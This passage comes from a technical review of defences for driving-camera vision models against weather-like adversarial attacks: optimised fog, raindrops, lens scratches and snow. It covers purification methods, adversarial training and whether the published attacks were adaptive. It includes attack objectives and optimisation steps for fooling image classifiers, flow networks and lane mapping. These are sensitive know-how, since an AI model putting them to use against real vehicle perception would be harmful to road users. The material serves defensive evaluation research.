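The weight λ sets the strength of the smoothing, and m is 0 for pixels that the method drops at random and 1 for the rest. Zhuang and colleagues dropped half the pixels and set λ to 0.03. In a row of 224 pixels, a fog bank whose brightness rises by 10 levels and falls again adds 20 to the second sum, however wide it is. A pattern that jumps by 10 levels at every pixel adds 2,230. The smoothing therefore flattens the fine pattern but tends to change the fog very little.

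This explains why fog should survive the filter, but the 68.3% may overstate how much of the attack survived. The filter also removes weak edges in the scene, and in fog all edges are weak. Smoothing a low-contrast picture may be causing some of the errors, in which case they would also occur with random fog. Zhuang and colleagues did not test random fog after filtering.

They also computed all three attacks without the filters, so none of the attacks was adaptive. In 2018, Athalye and colleagues broke both filters as defences against small-norm attacks, so the low figures for PGD and AutoAttack would probably be higher with an attacker who expects the filters.

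### Diffusion purification

A stronger cleaning method uses a diffusion model, a generative model that makes images by removing noise step by step. DiffPure (2022) is the standard example. It first adds random noise n to the attacked image:

x_t = √ᾱ x' + √(1 − ᾱ) n

The number ᾱ falls from 1 towards 0 as the number of noising steps t grows. A network trained on ordinary images then estimates the noise in x_t, removes a little of it, and repeats until none is left. The classifier receives the result. The noise is meant to drown out the attacker's pattern, and the network then restores the picture without it.

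The amount of noise is a compromise, because too little leaves the attack in place and too much destroys the scene. *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification* (Lee and Kim, 2023) tested between 30 and 300 noising steps out of 1,000. If pixel values run from −1 to 1, as is usual for these models, the noise has a standard deviation of about 14 to 99 brightness levels. As the noise increased, accuracy on clean images fell steadily, while accuracy under attack rose at first.

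Broad patterns are hard to remove this way because photographs themselves contain strong broad patterns. In a typical photograph, power falls roughly as 1/f², where f is the spatial frequency (the number of waves per unit of width), while the added noise has the same power at every frequency. If the two are equal at some frequency f₀, the image has about sixteen times the power of the noise at f₀/4, where the waves are four times as wide, and about one sixteenth at 4f₀.

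The best linear denoiser multiplies each frequency by S/(S + N), where S is the expected power of the image and N is the power of the noise. It keeps 50% of the pattern at f, where the two are equal, 94% at f/4 and 6% at 4f. It treats the attacker's changes and the scene alike, so it removes most fine adversarial noise but keeps most broad fog. A diffusion model is not linear, but it must also estimate the image from a noisy version. Reducing the share kept at f/4 to 50% would take sixteen times the noise power, which would also hide much of the scene. FogFool's starting fog is even more concentrated in broad patterns than an ordinary photograph, though Zhuang and colleagues did not test FogFool against diffusion purification.

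### How better attacks lowered the claimed robustness

Early results for diffusion purification looked excellent, partly because the defence is hard to attack. An attacker has to compute the gradient back through every denoising step, which takes a lot of memory, and the noise differs on every run. DiffPure saved memory with the adjoint method, which recomputes the steps backwards with a numerical solver, but solver errors can make the gradient inaccurate.

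Lee and Kim instead approximated the purifier with fewer, larger denoising steps so that they could compute gradients directly. They ran PGD for 200 steps and averaged each gradient over 20 random runs. On CIFAR-10, with a bound of 8 levels, DiffPure's accuracy fell from 74.4% under the adjoint attack to 46.8%. The accuracy of a similar purifier, GDMP, fell from 75.6% to 24.1%. AutoAttack, a ready-made suite, also overestimated DiffPure's robustness, leaving its accuracy at 63.6%. *DiffAttack* (2023) reports a similar drop for DiffPure-type purification, from 70.6% to 46.9%.

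*ADBM* (2024) still found the tests of DiffPure insufficient, so it used exact gradients and many random runs, scaling up the attack until it stopped improving. *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models* (2025) concludes that earlier work overestimated the benefit of diffusion models. A 2026 survey, *Adversarial Diffusion Across Modalities*, lists DiffPure as a defence that adaptive attacks can break. *Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification* (2026) notes that such attacks lowered the reported robustness of purification.

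Testing a purifier properly takes a lot of computation, which makes weak tests tempting. In *Keep It Real* (2025), an attack by a trained network with a bound of 8 levels did not reduce a diffusion purifier's accuracy, which was 68% without the attack and 69% with it. PGD on a weaker purifier with nine diffusion steps reduced worst-case accuracy to 14.1%, but each A100, a data-centre graphics processor, could process only 16 images a day. All of these results concern small-norm attacks. An attacker with a few dozen fog or drop parameters would need the same computation per gradient, but might need fewer steps.

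### Purification against blur, patches and wet roads

Nan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *NAPPure*, tested purification on disturbances closer to a dirty lens. They optimised a blur of the whole image, an opaque square at its centre, a smooth distortion, and a small-norm change. NAPPure, their own purifier, uses an explicit formula f(x, ε) for the disturbance and searches for the clean image x and the disturbance parameters ε together:

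minimise E‖D(x + σn) − x‖² + λ₁φ(ε) + λ₂‖x' − f(x, ε)‖²

In the first term, a diffusion model D removes test noise σn from the candidate image, which works best if the candidate looks natural. The second term penalises large disturbances. The third requires the candidate, once disturbed, to match the image the camera recorded. These are the accuracies on 512 small pictures of traffic signs:

| Defence | Clean | Blur | Square | Distortion | Small-norm |
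|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95.1% | 57.4% | 13.7% | 1.6% | 3.1% |
| DiffPure | 89.3% | 61.5% | 46.3% | 21.9% | 60.7% |
| NAPPure | 93.4–94.5% | 86.9% | 74.2% | 51.4% | 83.2% |

DiffPure hardly helped against blur and lowered the score on clean images by six points. NAPPure did much better, but the type of disturbance had to be specified in advance. A version that allowed for all four types scored 76.2% under blur and 57.2% with the square. On ImageNet's larger images, NAPPure scored barely higher than DiffPure under blur (21.5% compared with 20.8%).

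Nan and colleagues describe the attacks as white-box for each defence, but the attacks appear to have been too weak. On CIFAR-10, DiffPure kept 79.1% accuracy under their small-norm attack, whereas Lee and Kim had reduced it to 46.8% with the same bound. Nan and colleagues used a different diffusion model, which may explain part of the gap. Their accuracy figures for blur and squares, including those for NAPPure, are probably too high as well.

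The approach would still suit lens dirt, because f could represent the blending caused by a stain or the local blur caused by a drop. Its speed would be a problem in a car, because at the 500 iterations per frame used in the main tests, a camera recording 30 frames per second would require 15,000 runs of the diffusion model every second.

*Systematic Discovery of Semantic Attacks in Online Map Construction through Conditional Diffusion* (Wang, Song and colleagues, 2026) reports the most relevant recent test on a driving system, an attack on MapTR, a network that maps lanes and road boundaries from six cameras. The method, MIRAGE, uses a diffusion model to redraw each scene with slightly different shadows or wet patches, and searches for a version in which MapTR misses boundaries. MIRAGE requires full access to MapTR.

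On clean images, MapTR found 8.14 boundaries per scene. The table shows how many it found under attack and after cleaning. The median filter replaces each pixel with the median of its neighbourhood:

| Attack | No defence | JPEG, quality 75 | Median filter | DiffPure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 2.28 | 5.45 | 7.01 | 6.99 |
| Printed patch | 6.58 | 7.61 | 7.93 | 7.89 |
| MIRAGE | 3.44 | 4.35 | 5.12 | 4.97 |

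The filters and DiffPure restored 54% to 81% of the boundaries that PGD had hidden, but only 19% to 36% of those hidden by MIRAGE. Wang and colleagues did not optimise MIRAGE against any of the defences, so an adaptive attacker might do better. When the aim was to make MapTR draw boundaries that did not exist, DiffPure removed over three quarters of the false boundaries. Smoothing away an invented line may be easier for a purifier than restoring a faint one.

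*Gradient-Free Adversarial Purification with Diffusion Models* (2025) explains why such attacks are hard to remove. If a diffusion model produced the attacked image, a purifier based on the same kind of model will probably make little change to it. Blurring the image before purification improved accuracy by about ten points on average in the paper's tests, though the attacks tested did not imitate weather.

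### DriveGuard and corrupted video

Kyrkou, Papachristodoulou and Theocharides (2021), in *DriveGuard*, trained a much smaller network to repair driving video. The network is an autoencoder, which compresses the image and then reconstructs it, and it uses the previous frame as well as the current one. They assume that malicious software alters the camera image, but mention that dirt could have a similar effect.

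Three in four training images had several kinds of noise, lines and blank regions added at random places and in varying amounts. The rest were clean, so that the network would learn to leave undamaged images alone. Kyrkou and colleagues then ran a standard segmentation model on repaired images from a driving simulator. Averaged over five levels of damage, from none to extreme, the model classified 67.9% of pixels correctly with DriveGuard, 61.5% with a version of DriveGuard that used one frame, and 52.8% with a median filter. On undamaged images, accuracy stayed at 74.9% with DriveGuard.

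Only the two-frame version could fill in blank regions, because the previous frame may show what is missing. Like video deraining, it is less useful against a mark on the lens, which covers the same pixels in both frames.

Kyrkou and colleagues did not optimise any of the corruptions or test an attacker who knew about DriveGuard. The simulated scenes included rain and clouds, but the network had to reproduce these as part of the picture, so it learned to keep weather and would probably keep an attacker's fog as well.

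### Whether cleaning has to tell an attack from weather

None of these methods can distinguish an attacker's fog from real fog. The effect of JPEG compression and total-variation smoothing on a pattern depends on how fine and strong it is, whatever its origin. The effect of a diffusion purifier depends on how natural the image looks, so it will tend to keep both kinds of fog if its training photographs include fog, and may alter both if they do not.

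A classifier that only has to recognise objects doesn't need to distinguish attacks from real weather or dirt, because it has to be right in either case. Attacks and ordinary conditions can also cause the same failures. In unaltered driving scenes, MapTR missed at least one boundary or lane divider in 97.5% of samples. Most of these errors were harmless, but in some of the worst scenes they led a route planner off the road. The distinction matters if the system is supposed to report tampering, since ordinary weather would otherwise trigger a report.

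A cleaning method can therefore try to remove all fog. Sun, Fu and colleagues (2023), in *Defense against Adversarial Cloud Attack on Remote Sensing Salient Object Detection*, did this for clouds in aerial images. They alternated between optimising clouds to fool a fixed object detector and training a network, DefenseNet, to remove them. They also varied the clouds randomly so that DefenseNet would not learn only one attack. This is closer to adversarial training than Zhai and colleagues' mixed rain layers, because the attacker makes new clouds throughout training.

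Sun, Fu and colleagues optimise the attack against the detector alone, not through DefenseNet. They call the test white-box because DefenseNet had seen that type of attack in training, but here it counts as a test against an attacker who does not know the defence. Clouds optimised through both networks might contain shapes that DefenseNet mistakes for part of the ground.

Removing fog can also magnify whatever the cleaning method misses, just as undoing a stain magnifies camera noise. At FogFool's blend of 0.6, restoring the scene's contrast multiplies it by 2.5. If a dehazing network estimates the general fog correctly but misses the attacker's optimised pattern, the classifier receives a clear-looking picture in which that pattern has grown from about 10 levels to 24.

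## Training on generated raindrops

Engineers can also leave the camera image as it is and train the recognition model to cope with dirt. This requires many images in which drops cause errors, and real ones take a long time to collect. In *Adversarial Attack with Raindrops*, Liu, Lu and colleagues (2023) built AdvRD, which generates such images, and retrained three classifiers on its output. They then tested the classifiers with real water on a pane of glass.

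### A generator with a classifier attached

AdvRD is a GAN with an extra network. Liu and colleagues trained it on 1,119 pairs of photographs, each showing one scene with and without raindrops. The generator G receives a clean image b and a hidden variable z, a list of 64 random numbers that determines the drops. It also uses features of the clean image, because how a drop looks depends on the scene behind it.

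During training, an encoder turns each real raindrop image into a mean and a variance for z. One term of the loss, L_z, pulls the resulting distribution towards a standard normal, so that a random draw of z should later give plausible drops. Another term, L_p, sums the absolute pixel differences between the generated and the clean image, which favours drops that change only part of the picture. As in any GAN, the discriminator D pushes the generator towards realistic images.

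Few of the drops made this way fooled a classifier. Liu and colleagues therefore added a "transfer classifier" C, a ResNet50 network trained on ImageNet, and gave the generator this loss:

L_G = log(1 − D(G(b, z))) + 100 L_z + 100 L_p + 0.8 |L_C(G(x, z), y) − η|

Here x is a clean image that C recognises correctly, y is its label, L_C is the classifier's loss, and η is a target for that loss, set to 2. If L_C is the usual cross-entropy (the negative logarithm of the probability that the classifier gives the correct class), the last term is smallest when this probability is e⁻², or about 14%. That is often low enough for an error, and damaging the image further does not reduce the term. With η at 10, the target probability falls to about 0.005%. The drops fooled classifiers more often at this setting but looked less like real ones.

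The team measured realism with the Fréchet inception distance, which compares the statistics of two sets of images. They split the photographs into two halves and compared the first half, which had real drops, with two versions of the second. The distance was 33.3 when the second half had real drops and 34.0 when it had generated ones. These are almost the same, but differences between the scenes in the two halves may account for most of each distance. A third comparison, using the clean images, would have shown how much the drops contribute.

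### The search over the hidden variable

To attack a model f, Liu and colleagues freeze the generator and look for the drops that raise the model's loss most:

maximise L(f(G(x, z)), y) over z, subject to ‖z‖ < ε_z

This is the general attack from the first section, with z as the parameters of the dirt. A white-box attacker draws a random z and improves it with the gradient:

z ← z + 0.05 · sign(∇_z L(f(G(x, z)), y))

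The search takes up to ten steps from each of up to 25 random starting points and stops at the first error. Ten steps can change each of the 64 numbers by at most 0.5, which is half the standard deviation of a random draw. The search therefore stays near each starting point, and taking more steps might find more errors. The black-box attacker does not use the gradient. It draws 25 random values of z and keeps one that causes an error.

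Using gradients made the attack much more successful on NIPS-17, a set of 1,000 photographs from a competition on adversarial attacks. On three ordinary classifiers, the white-box attack, which uses gradients, succeeded on 88% to 91% of the images, and the black-box attack succeeded on 48% to 59%. The black-box attack also succeeded more than half the time against three models adversarially trained to resist small pixel changes.

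Both attacks choose new drops for every image, so the rates for a fixed pattern, such as a sticker, would probably be lower.

### Half clean, half wet

As a defence, Liu and colleagues converted a random half of the training images into AdvRD images in each epoch (one pass through the training data) and left the other half clean. They trained a ResNet50 this way and tested it on NIPS-17. They also trained two smaller ResNet18 networks to recognise traffic signs, one for 45 classes of Chinese signs from TT-100K and the other for 43 classes of German signs from GTSRB.

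| Measure | NIPS-17 | TT-100K | GTSRB |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy, before training on drops | 76.13% | 98.11% | 97.52% |
| Clean accuracy, after | 73.37% | 99.67% | 98.99% |
| Success of generated drops, before | 64.5% | 72.6% | 66.6% |
| Success of generated drops, after | 29.0% | 18.2% | 23.5% |
| Success of real drops, before | 92% | 54% | 59% |
| Success of real drops, after | 69% | 27% | 37% |

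Training reduced the number of successful attacks by 55% to 75% for generated drops and by 25% to 50% for real drops. The improvement on real drops matters more, because the models had trained only on generated ones. Liu and colleagues note that the objects in the misread images remain complete and clear to a person. The images therefore still contain the information needed for a correct answer, which is a reason to expect training to help.

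Training on drops lowered the photograph classifier's clean accuracy by almost three points but raised it for both sign classifiers. On TT-100K, the error rate on clean signs fell from 1.89% to 0.33%. The drops may add useful variety to a fairly uniform set of training signs, but the retrained networks may also have improved because they trained for longer.

The table's accuracies of 76.13% and 73.37% cannot come from the 1,000 photographs of NIPS-17, where each image counts for 0.1 points, so the team probably measured them on ImageNet. The success rates for real drops are all whole numbers, which suggests the team tested 100 images per dataset. In that case, the 22-point fall on GTSRB has a margin of error of about 14 points. The improvement is probably real on all three datasets, but its size is uncertain.

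Liu and colleagues also did not train a classifier on drops from a generator that had no classifier attached, so it is unclear whether the drops have to be harmful or whether ordinary generated drops would have worked as well. Zhai and colleagues' deraining experiment has a similar gap.

### Five seconds of wet glass

For the physical test, the team sprayed small drops of water on a pane of glass, placed it in front of a camera, and showed the clean images one by one on a computer screen. They moved and turned the glass at random for five seconds per image. They counted the attack as a success if the classifier misclassified at least one frame of the video.

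One error in five seconds is a strict standard for the defender. At 30 frames per second, which is an assumption, the video has 150 frames. If each frame independently has a probability p of an error, the success rate is

1 − (1 − p)¹⁵⁰

A rate of 92% then corresponds to a p of about 1.7%, and 69% to about 0.8%. The same calculation gives 0.5% and 0.2% for TT-100K, and 0.6% and 0.3% for GTSRB. On this reading, the models rarely made errors even before the extra training, which roughly halved their error rate. The fall from 92% to 69% looks small only because the classifier has so many frames in which it can fail.

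Real frames are not independent, though, because the glass moves smoothly and neighbouring frames show nearly the same drops in nearly the same places. If five seconds of video contain only ten distinct positions of the glass, the error rates per position on NIPS-17 are 22% before training and 11% after.

Drops also fool a model more easily on some images than on others. In the black-box attack, five random draws of z were enough to fool a ResNet50 on 51.2% of the images. If every draw on every image were equally likely to succeed, each would have a 13% chance, and 25 draws would succeed on 97% of the images. In the tests on six other classifiers, where 25 draws was the default, the attack succeeded on only 48% to 63%. Almost any drops will fool a model on some images, while almost none will on others. A success rate of 92% could likewise come from many images with a few misread frames each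 or from images that the classifier misread in most frames. The share of misread frames would distinguish these cases, but Liu and colleagues do not report it.

They also report no test with dry glass. Filming a screen changes the colours and adds noise, and the photograph classifier already makes errors on about a quarter of clean images. Some of the 92% could therefore have occurred without any water.

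In a car, a system that compares several frames would filter out most isolated mistakes. The classifier's confidence could also help, since it was below 54% for four of five misread signs that Liu and colleagues show.

### Whether the attacker adapted

Picking the worst frame from five seconds of water moving randomly on the glass is a short random search, so an attacker who can plan the position of each drop should do better. In the AdvRain simulations by Guesmi and colleagues, optimised drops did far more harm than randomly placed ones. An attacker who prepares a lens could therefore exceed the 69%, 27% and 37% left after training.

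The results for generated drops are harder to interpret because Liu and colleagues do not clearly state whether they reran the gradient search on the retrained models. The table probably describes the black-box attack. Its starting figure for the photograph classifier, 64.5%, is well below the 84% to 91% that the gradient search reached on six other models and much closer to the black-box results, including 63.4% in a separate test with 25 random draws. If the team repeated the random draws on each retrained model, the attacker adapted only by trying again. If they reused the earlier images, the experiment was a transfer test.

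On the three ordinary classifiers, the gradient search had a success rate 29 to 42 percentage points higher than random draws. After training on drops, random draws succeeded on 29.0% of the images, so a gradient search could still succeed on many more, but nobody knows how many.

An attacker could also retrain the generator. AdvRD's transfer classifier is an ordinary ResNet50, so the generator learned which drops fool a model that was never trained on them. Using the defended model as the transfer classifier would steer the generator towards drops that fool that model too. The attacker could also raise η and accept less realistic drops.

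In full adversarial training, the attack targets the model's current state throughout training. Liu and colleagues make new AdvRD images in every epoch but do not say which model these images are meant to fool. If the target was always the original model, the method is closer to training on varied, difficult raindrops than to adversarial training.

### Worn signs

Irshad, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Wear and Tear*, use almost the same method to imitate wear on traffic signs. They trained a GAN on 4,529 photographs of clean and damaged signs to add rust, cracks, fading and dirt. The damage is on the sign rather than the lens, so it moves and shrinks with the sign. The attack searches over values of the GAN's hidden variable, trying up to 450 versions of the damage, and needs only the classifier's confidence scores.

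They then retrained a ResNet18 with such damage on half of its training images. Accuracy under attack rose from 4.6% to 50.7% on their larger dataset and from 1.3% to 36.4% on the other, with no loss of accuracy on clean signs. They do not state whether they repeated the search on the retrained models. Diffusion purification gave similar or better accuracy under attack, 52.5% and 48.5%, but lowered accuracy on clean signs by 4 and 13 points. In that test, they apparently did not adapt the attack to the purifier.

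Irshad and colleagues' test on photographs of real damaged signs includes a comparison that Liu and colleagues left out. The classifier recognised 90.1% of the signs after ordinary training, 93.4% after training with standard image corruptions such as noise and blur, and 95.4% after training with optimised damage. Standard corruptions provided more than half of the gain. Irshad and colleagues did not train a model on random damage from the same GAN, so the remaining two percentage points could have come from either the realism of the damage or the optimisation.

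### Scratches on the lens

The clearest adaptive test of training on lens damage comes from *Scratched Lenses, Shifted Depth* (He, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026), which uses scratches to attack networks that estimate distance from a single image. A scratch on the lens or its cover turns a headlight or bright reflection into a streak of light, and a streak across a car can make the car seem nearer or farther away. The attacker optimises four numbers, the angle and position of each of two scratches, so that the same scratches work on a whole sequence of frames.

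To defend a network called md4all, He and colleagues trained it for ten further epochs and added simulated scratches to each image with a probability of one half. They then optimised new scratches against the retrained network. The table shows how far the attack shifted the estimated distance of the target car:

| Conditions and aim of the attack | Original md4all | After training on scratches |
|---|---|---|
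| Day, car appears closer | −15.7% | −13.5% |
| Day, car appears farther | +11.5% | +11.4% |
| Night, car appears closer | −32.4% | −33.5% |
| Night, car appears farther | +23.0% | +20.2% |

Training hardly helped, and at night it made one of the two attacks slightly stronger. It also raised the network's ordinary error at night from 13.9% to 19.8%. He and colleagues call the method adversarial training, but they chose the training scratches at random. Most random scratches may produce no streak near a car, in which case the network would rarely have trained on harmful ones. Training on optimised scratches might work better. The attack needs about 100 evaluations, and md4all processes a frame in 14.6 milliseconds, so finding harmful scratches takes roughly 1.5 seconds per frame, which is slow for a large training set but feasible.

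He and colleagues changed the attack after training, as an adaptive attacker would, and found that the defence gave almost no protection. This result shows why the missing gradient test matters, although AdvRD's defence may not fail in the same way, since the task, the damage and the choice of training examples all differ.

They also engraved optimised scratches by hand into acrylic and glass covers and filmed an approaching car through them. In the strongest daytime case, a car that appeared about 20 metres away through a clean cover appeared about 26 metres away through the scratched one. But they tested the defence only on digital images, so nobody knows how the retrained network would respond to the real covers.

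### Real mud and the distance to the glass

Training on real dirt avoids the question of whether generated dirt is realistic enough. Park, Choi and colleagues, in *CLP*, photographed scenes with a smartphone through glass plates carrying mud, water drops or condensation. A 3D-printed holder kept each plate 0, 1, 3 or 5 centimetres from the lens. They used 240 scenes to train segmentation networks and 60 to test them. They did not optimise any of the dirt to cause errors.

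Mud reduced accuracy far more than water drops did. Mask2Former, a network trained on the clean and dirty images, had a mean intersection over union of 40.3% with clean glass at 5 centimetres, 37.4% with drops and 17.3% with mud. SoMA, which builds on a large pretrained model but was trained only on images taken without glass, scored 57.5%, 51.5% and 22.5%. In this comparison, a stronger starting model helped more than training on dirty images, but the two networks differ in too many ways to show what such training would have added to SoMA.

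The dirt in the training set also has to suit the camera. Park and colleagues trained two image-restoration networks on their own photographs and, separately, on an earlier dataset of dirty smartphone lenses. On muddy images from the new set, the networks trained on the earlier one scored 4.9 and 6.9 dB lower than those trained on the new one. Different scenes may explain part of this gap, but the position of the dirt also changes its appearance. A car maker that trains on drops from one arrangement of lens and glass may therefore not get the same benefit with a camera behind a different cover.

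No published study appears to have trained a model on optimised drops, mud or stains, optimised new marks against the retrained model, and filmed those marks through a real lens. Testers could do this with simple equipment. They could print the new marks on glass plates, mount the plates in a holder like the one Park and colleagues used, and film traffic signs through them. For comparison, they could also film through plates with random drops and through a clean plate. A suitable starting point would be the optimised mud and stains of Xu and colleagues, who have already attacked detectors in physical experiments.

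## Training on random snow

Falling snow is easier to simulate than drops on glass, because a program can draw it without a trained generator. In *Distracting Downpour*, Schmalfuss, Mehl and Bruhn (2023) retrained a network on randomly placed snow and then attacked it with optimised weather. This appears to be the most direct published test of weather augmentation against a weather-like attack.

### Measuring damage to optical flow

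The network estimates optical flow, the movement of each pixel from one video frame to the next, which robots use for navigation. Its output gives every pixel an arrow with a horizontal and a vertical part. The average endpoint error (AEE) is the average distance between the tips of the arrows in two such outputs, f and g, over all N pixels:

AEE(f, g) = (1/N) Σ ‖f_i − g_i‖

If one output moves a pixel 3 to the right and 4 down, and the other leaves it in place, the error at that pixel is 5.

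Schmalfuss and colleagues measure the damage from snow by comparing the network's output on snowy frames with its output on the clean frames, not with the true motion. The result is a shift in pixels, so it can't be compared with an attack success rate. This measure also treats a correct estimate of a single snowflake's motion as damage. In *RobustSpring*, Oei, Schmalfuss and colleagues (2025) measure stability separately from accuracy because a network that always gives the same answer is perfectly stable but useless.

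### How the snow is placed and optimised

The images come from Sintel, a dataset made from an animated film. The dataset also supplies the depth of each pixel and the position of the camera. The program scatters 3,000 flakes at random through the visible space. Each flake is a small grey image, which the program rotates at random, shrinks according to its distance and blurs as an out-of-focus lens would.

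A flake at position p falls by m between the two frames. If P projects a point onto the image and T accounts for the camera's movement, the flake appears at these places:

u₁ = P(p + δ₁) and u₂ = P(T(p + δ₁) + m + δ₂)

The offsets δ₁ and δ₂ are zero in random snow, and the attacker can change them. Both of a flake's image positions follow from one point in space, so a near flake moves further across the picture than a distant one, as in a real film.

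Flakes also have to disappear behind objects. A sudden switch from visible to hidden has no useful gradient, so the program uses a smooth one:

V = 1 / (1 + exp(β(d − D)))

Here d is the flake's depth and D is the scene's depth at that pixel. For a flake 0.1 units behind a wall, V is almost zero at the sharp setting used to draw images (β = 250) but about 5% at the softer setting used to compute gradients (β = 30). The program then adds each flake's colour to the picture, weighted by its transparency.

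The same program draws rain by spreading each particle into 20 fainter copies along its path. It draws sparks as reddish particles with more varied motion, and fog as 60 large, faint puffs.

The attack tries to make the network report that nothing moves. It adjusts the offsets, colours and transparencies to minimise

AEE(f', 0) + (1000/n) Σ ‖δ_t,j‖² / d_t,j

where f' is the output on the altered frames, n is the number of particles, and the sum runs over both frames t and all particles j. The second term keeps the offsets small but lets distant particles move further, since their movement is less visible. The attack is white-box and takes 750 steps.

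In a preliminary test, optimising grey flakes raised the error of RAFT, a widely used flow network, from 3.80 to 8.32 pixels on the same frames. The flakes hardly changed position, and Schmalfuss and colleagues say that a human observer cannot tell optimised snow from random snow.

Schmalfuss and colleagues present the method as a test of worst-case weather rather than a threat on the road, because nobody can arrange real snow this way.

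### RAFT after training on snow

For the defence, they repeated the last stage of RAFT's training three times, adding random snow to none, half or all of the frames from "Sintel final", the more realistic version of the film. They presumably kept the motion of the scene behind the snow as the correct answer, so that the network would learn to ignore the flakes. The table shows the error in pixels:

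| Weather in the test | No snow in training | Snow on 50% | Snow on 100% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random snow | 4.19 | 0.91 | 0.83 |
| Random rain | 3.60 | 1.66 | 1.37 |
| Random sparks | 3.64 | 1.29 | 1.32 |
| Random fog | 3.54 | 3.52 | 3.57 |
| Optimised snow | 9.93 | 3.76 | 3.48 |
| Optimised rain | 8.02 | 5.96 | 5.61 |
| Optimised sparks | 8.47 | 5.68 | 5.49 |
| Optimised fog | 0.87 | 0.93 | 1.04 |

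Adding only random snow to half of the training frames reduced the network's error from optimised snow by 62%. It also reduced the error from other small, bright particles, by 26% for optimised rain and 33% for optimised sparks, but it did not help against fog. That gap matters for driving because random fog shifted the original RAFT's output on KITTI's real street scenes by 2.98 pixels, almost as much as random snow did (3.08 pixels).

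Training on random snow reduced the damage from random snow more than the damage from optimised snow. Optimised snow shifted the output 2.4 times as far as random snow when the network was trained without snow, and 4.1 times as far when half of the training frames had snow. The random and optimised tests used different images, so neither ratio is exact, but the increase is meaningful because each test used the same images for all three networks. A team that tested only random snow would have reported a 78% reduction and overestimated the protection against an attacker.

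Accuracy on unaltered images was best overall with snow on half of the frames:

| Error on unaltered images | No snow | 50% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sintel clean, in pixels | 1.642 | 1.589 | 1.551 |
| Sintel final, in pixels | 3.167 | 3.155 | 3.384 |
| KITTI, share of pixels with large errors | 5.65% | 5.54% | 5.69% |

The 50% version beat ordinary training on all three measures, though by only 0.4% on Sintel final. With snow on every frame, the error on Sintel final rose by 7%, perhaps because the network no longer saw any of those frames without snow. Schmalfuss and colleagues report one result per setting, so the smaller differences may be due to chance. Retraining without any snow had already reduced the error caused by optimised snow from 11.20 pixels, for the published RAFT, to 9.93.

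### Whether the attack was strong enough

The attack appears to have been adaptive. Schmalfuss and colleagues used the same attack settings for the retrained networks as for the original ones, which suggests that they optimised new weather against each. Reused snow would probably have done little more harm than random snow. *Attacking Motion Estimation with Adversarial Snow* (Schmalfuss, Mehl and Bruhn, 2022) had found that snow optimised against one network transfers poorly to others. With random snow, the output of a network called GMA was on average 12.25 pixels from zero motion. Snow optimised against GMA reduced this distance to 4.42 pixels, but snow optimised against two other networks reduced it only to 10.33 and 10.67.

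The choice of frames is a bigger concern. The optimised tests used 115 pairs of frames, the first five from each of 23 scenes in the Sintel training set. The snow-trained networks had therefore already been trained on these scenes in snow, although with different flakes. They may have partly memorised the correct motion, in which case optimised snow could do more damage in a new scene. The random-weather tests used Sintel's separate test scenes, so the improvement against random weather does extend to new scenes.

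The optimiser also made little use of colour and transparency. In the preliminary test with grey flakes, changing only these two properties with a learning rate (step size) of 0.001 harmed three of six networks more than changing everything together with a learning rate of 0.00001, although an attacker with more freedom should never do worse.

The small learning rate is the likely cause. Adam, the optimisation method, rarely moves a value by more than the learning rate in one step, so 750 steps at 0.00001 add up to at most about 0.0075. For colour or transparency, this is less than half a percent of the full range. The main attacks used this learning rate too, so they relied almost entirely on position. Larger steps for colour could probably push the error above 3.76.

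The fog attack seems to have failed. Optimised fog did less damage than random fog for all six networks in the main comparison. For the published RAFT, the error was 0.92 pixels with optimised fog and 3.59 with random fog. The 115 pairs may be unusually easy in fog, or the tiny steps may have left the large puffs almost where they started. In either case, the slight rise from 0.87 to 1.04 after snow training does not show how that training affects resistance to well-optimised fog.

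### Random or worst-case weather in training

Schmalfuss and colleagues did not train a network on optimised snow, which would take far longer than training on random snow. Optimising snow for Sintel's test set alone can take several days on an A100 graphics processor, while random snow adds almost no time to training.

Martínez-Martínez, Brown and colleagues (2026), in *From Snow to Rain*, compared the two approaches on a simpler task, recognising 14 types of traffic sign in images of 32 by 32 pixels. A generator that had learned from examples added snow or rain to the training images. One version of the training used a random setting of the generator's hidden variable, another tried ten settings and kept the most harmful, and a third searched for a harmful setting with ten gradient steps. The table gives the accuracy in the heaviest simulated snow and rain, averaged over five training runs:

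| Training | Snow | Rain |
|---|---|---|
| Clean images only | below 70% | 57.9% |
| Random weather | 76.1% | 59.2% |
| Most harmful of ten | 76.2% | 59.5% |
| Gradient search | 75.8% | 62.8% |

Using a gradient search to find harmful training examples did not help in snow but added a few points in rain. Training on milder rain worked better still, even for the test images with the heaviest rain, with 66.1% for random weather and 70.2% for the gradient search. Martínez-Martínez and colleagues conclude that random weather is sufficient, with no statistically significant loss, but this four-point difference was significant, with a 95% confidence interval of about 1 to 7 points.

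The added images also have to resemble the weather. A model trained with AugMix, which combines general alterations such as rotations and colour changes, was only 29.7% accurate in the heaviest rain, about half the accuracy of a model trained on clean images alone. Adversarial training with small-norm changes reached 54.0%, also worse than clean training.

All these tests used the dataset's own simulated weather, which nobody had optimised against the networks. They show that training on random examples prepares a network for ordinary snow nearly as well as training on harmful ones, but the difference might be larger against an attacker. Martínez-Martínez and colleagues could have checked this by running their gradient search against each trained network.

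No other study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have tested weather augmentation against optimised weather. In RobustSpring, a benchmark by Oei and colleagues that covers 20 kinds of image damage, rain and snow disturbed flow networks most, but none of the weather was optimised. The benchmark also provides no damaged training images, to discourage developers from tuning their networks to it.

Researchers could test the defence further with existing tools. *FlowBench* runs 57 trained flow networks through nine attacks and 23 kinds of ordinary damage. *Adverse Weather Optical Flow* (2024) provides recordings of real rain, fog and snow, which researchers could use to check whether training on drawn snow helps outdoors. In *A Semantic Decoupling–Based Two-Stage Rainy-Day Attack for Revealing Weather Robustness Deficiencies* (2026), Hu, Chen and colleagues optimise raindrops and changes in lighting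 to mislead models that combine images and text, so testers could also try the defence on tasks other than optical flow.

### A drone detector trained on fog

Training can only help while the image still contains the object. Levy Birkental, Mohammadi Ziabari and Alsahag (2026) show this in *Evaluating the Robustness of Anti-UAV Detection under Controlled Fog Degradation*, using a YOLOv5 model that detects drones from the ground. They trained one version on clear images and another on an equal mix of clear and foggy ones. They used synthetic fog at ten densities and did not optimise it to cause errors.

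They blend each image with mid-grey, as in the haze model from the first section. The share of the scene that remains visible is

t = exp(−βd), with d = √(image width) − 0.04ρ

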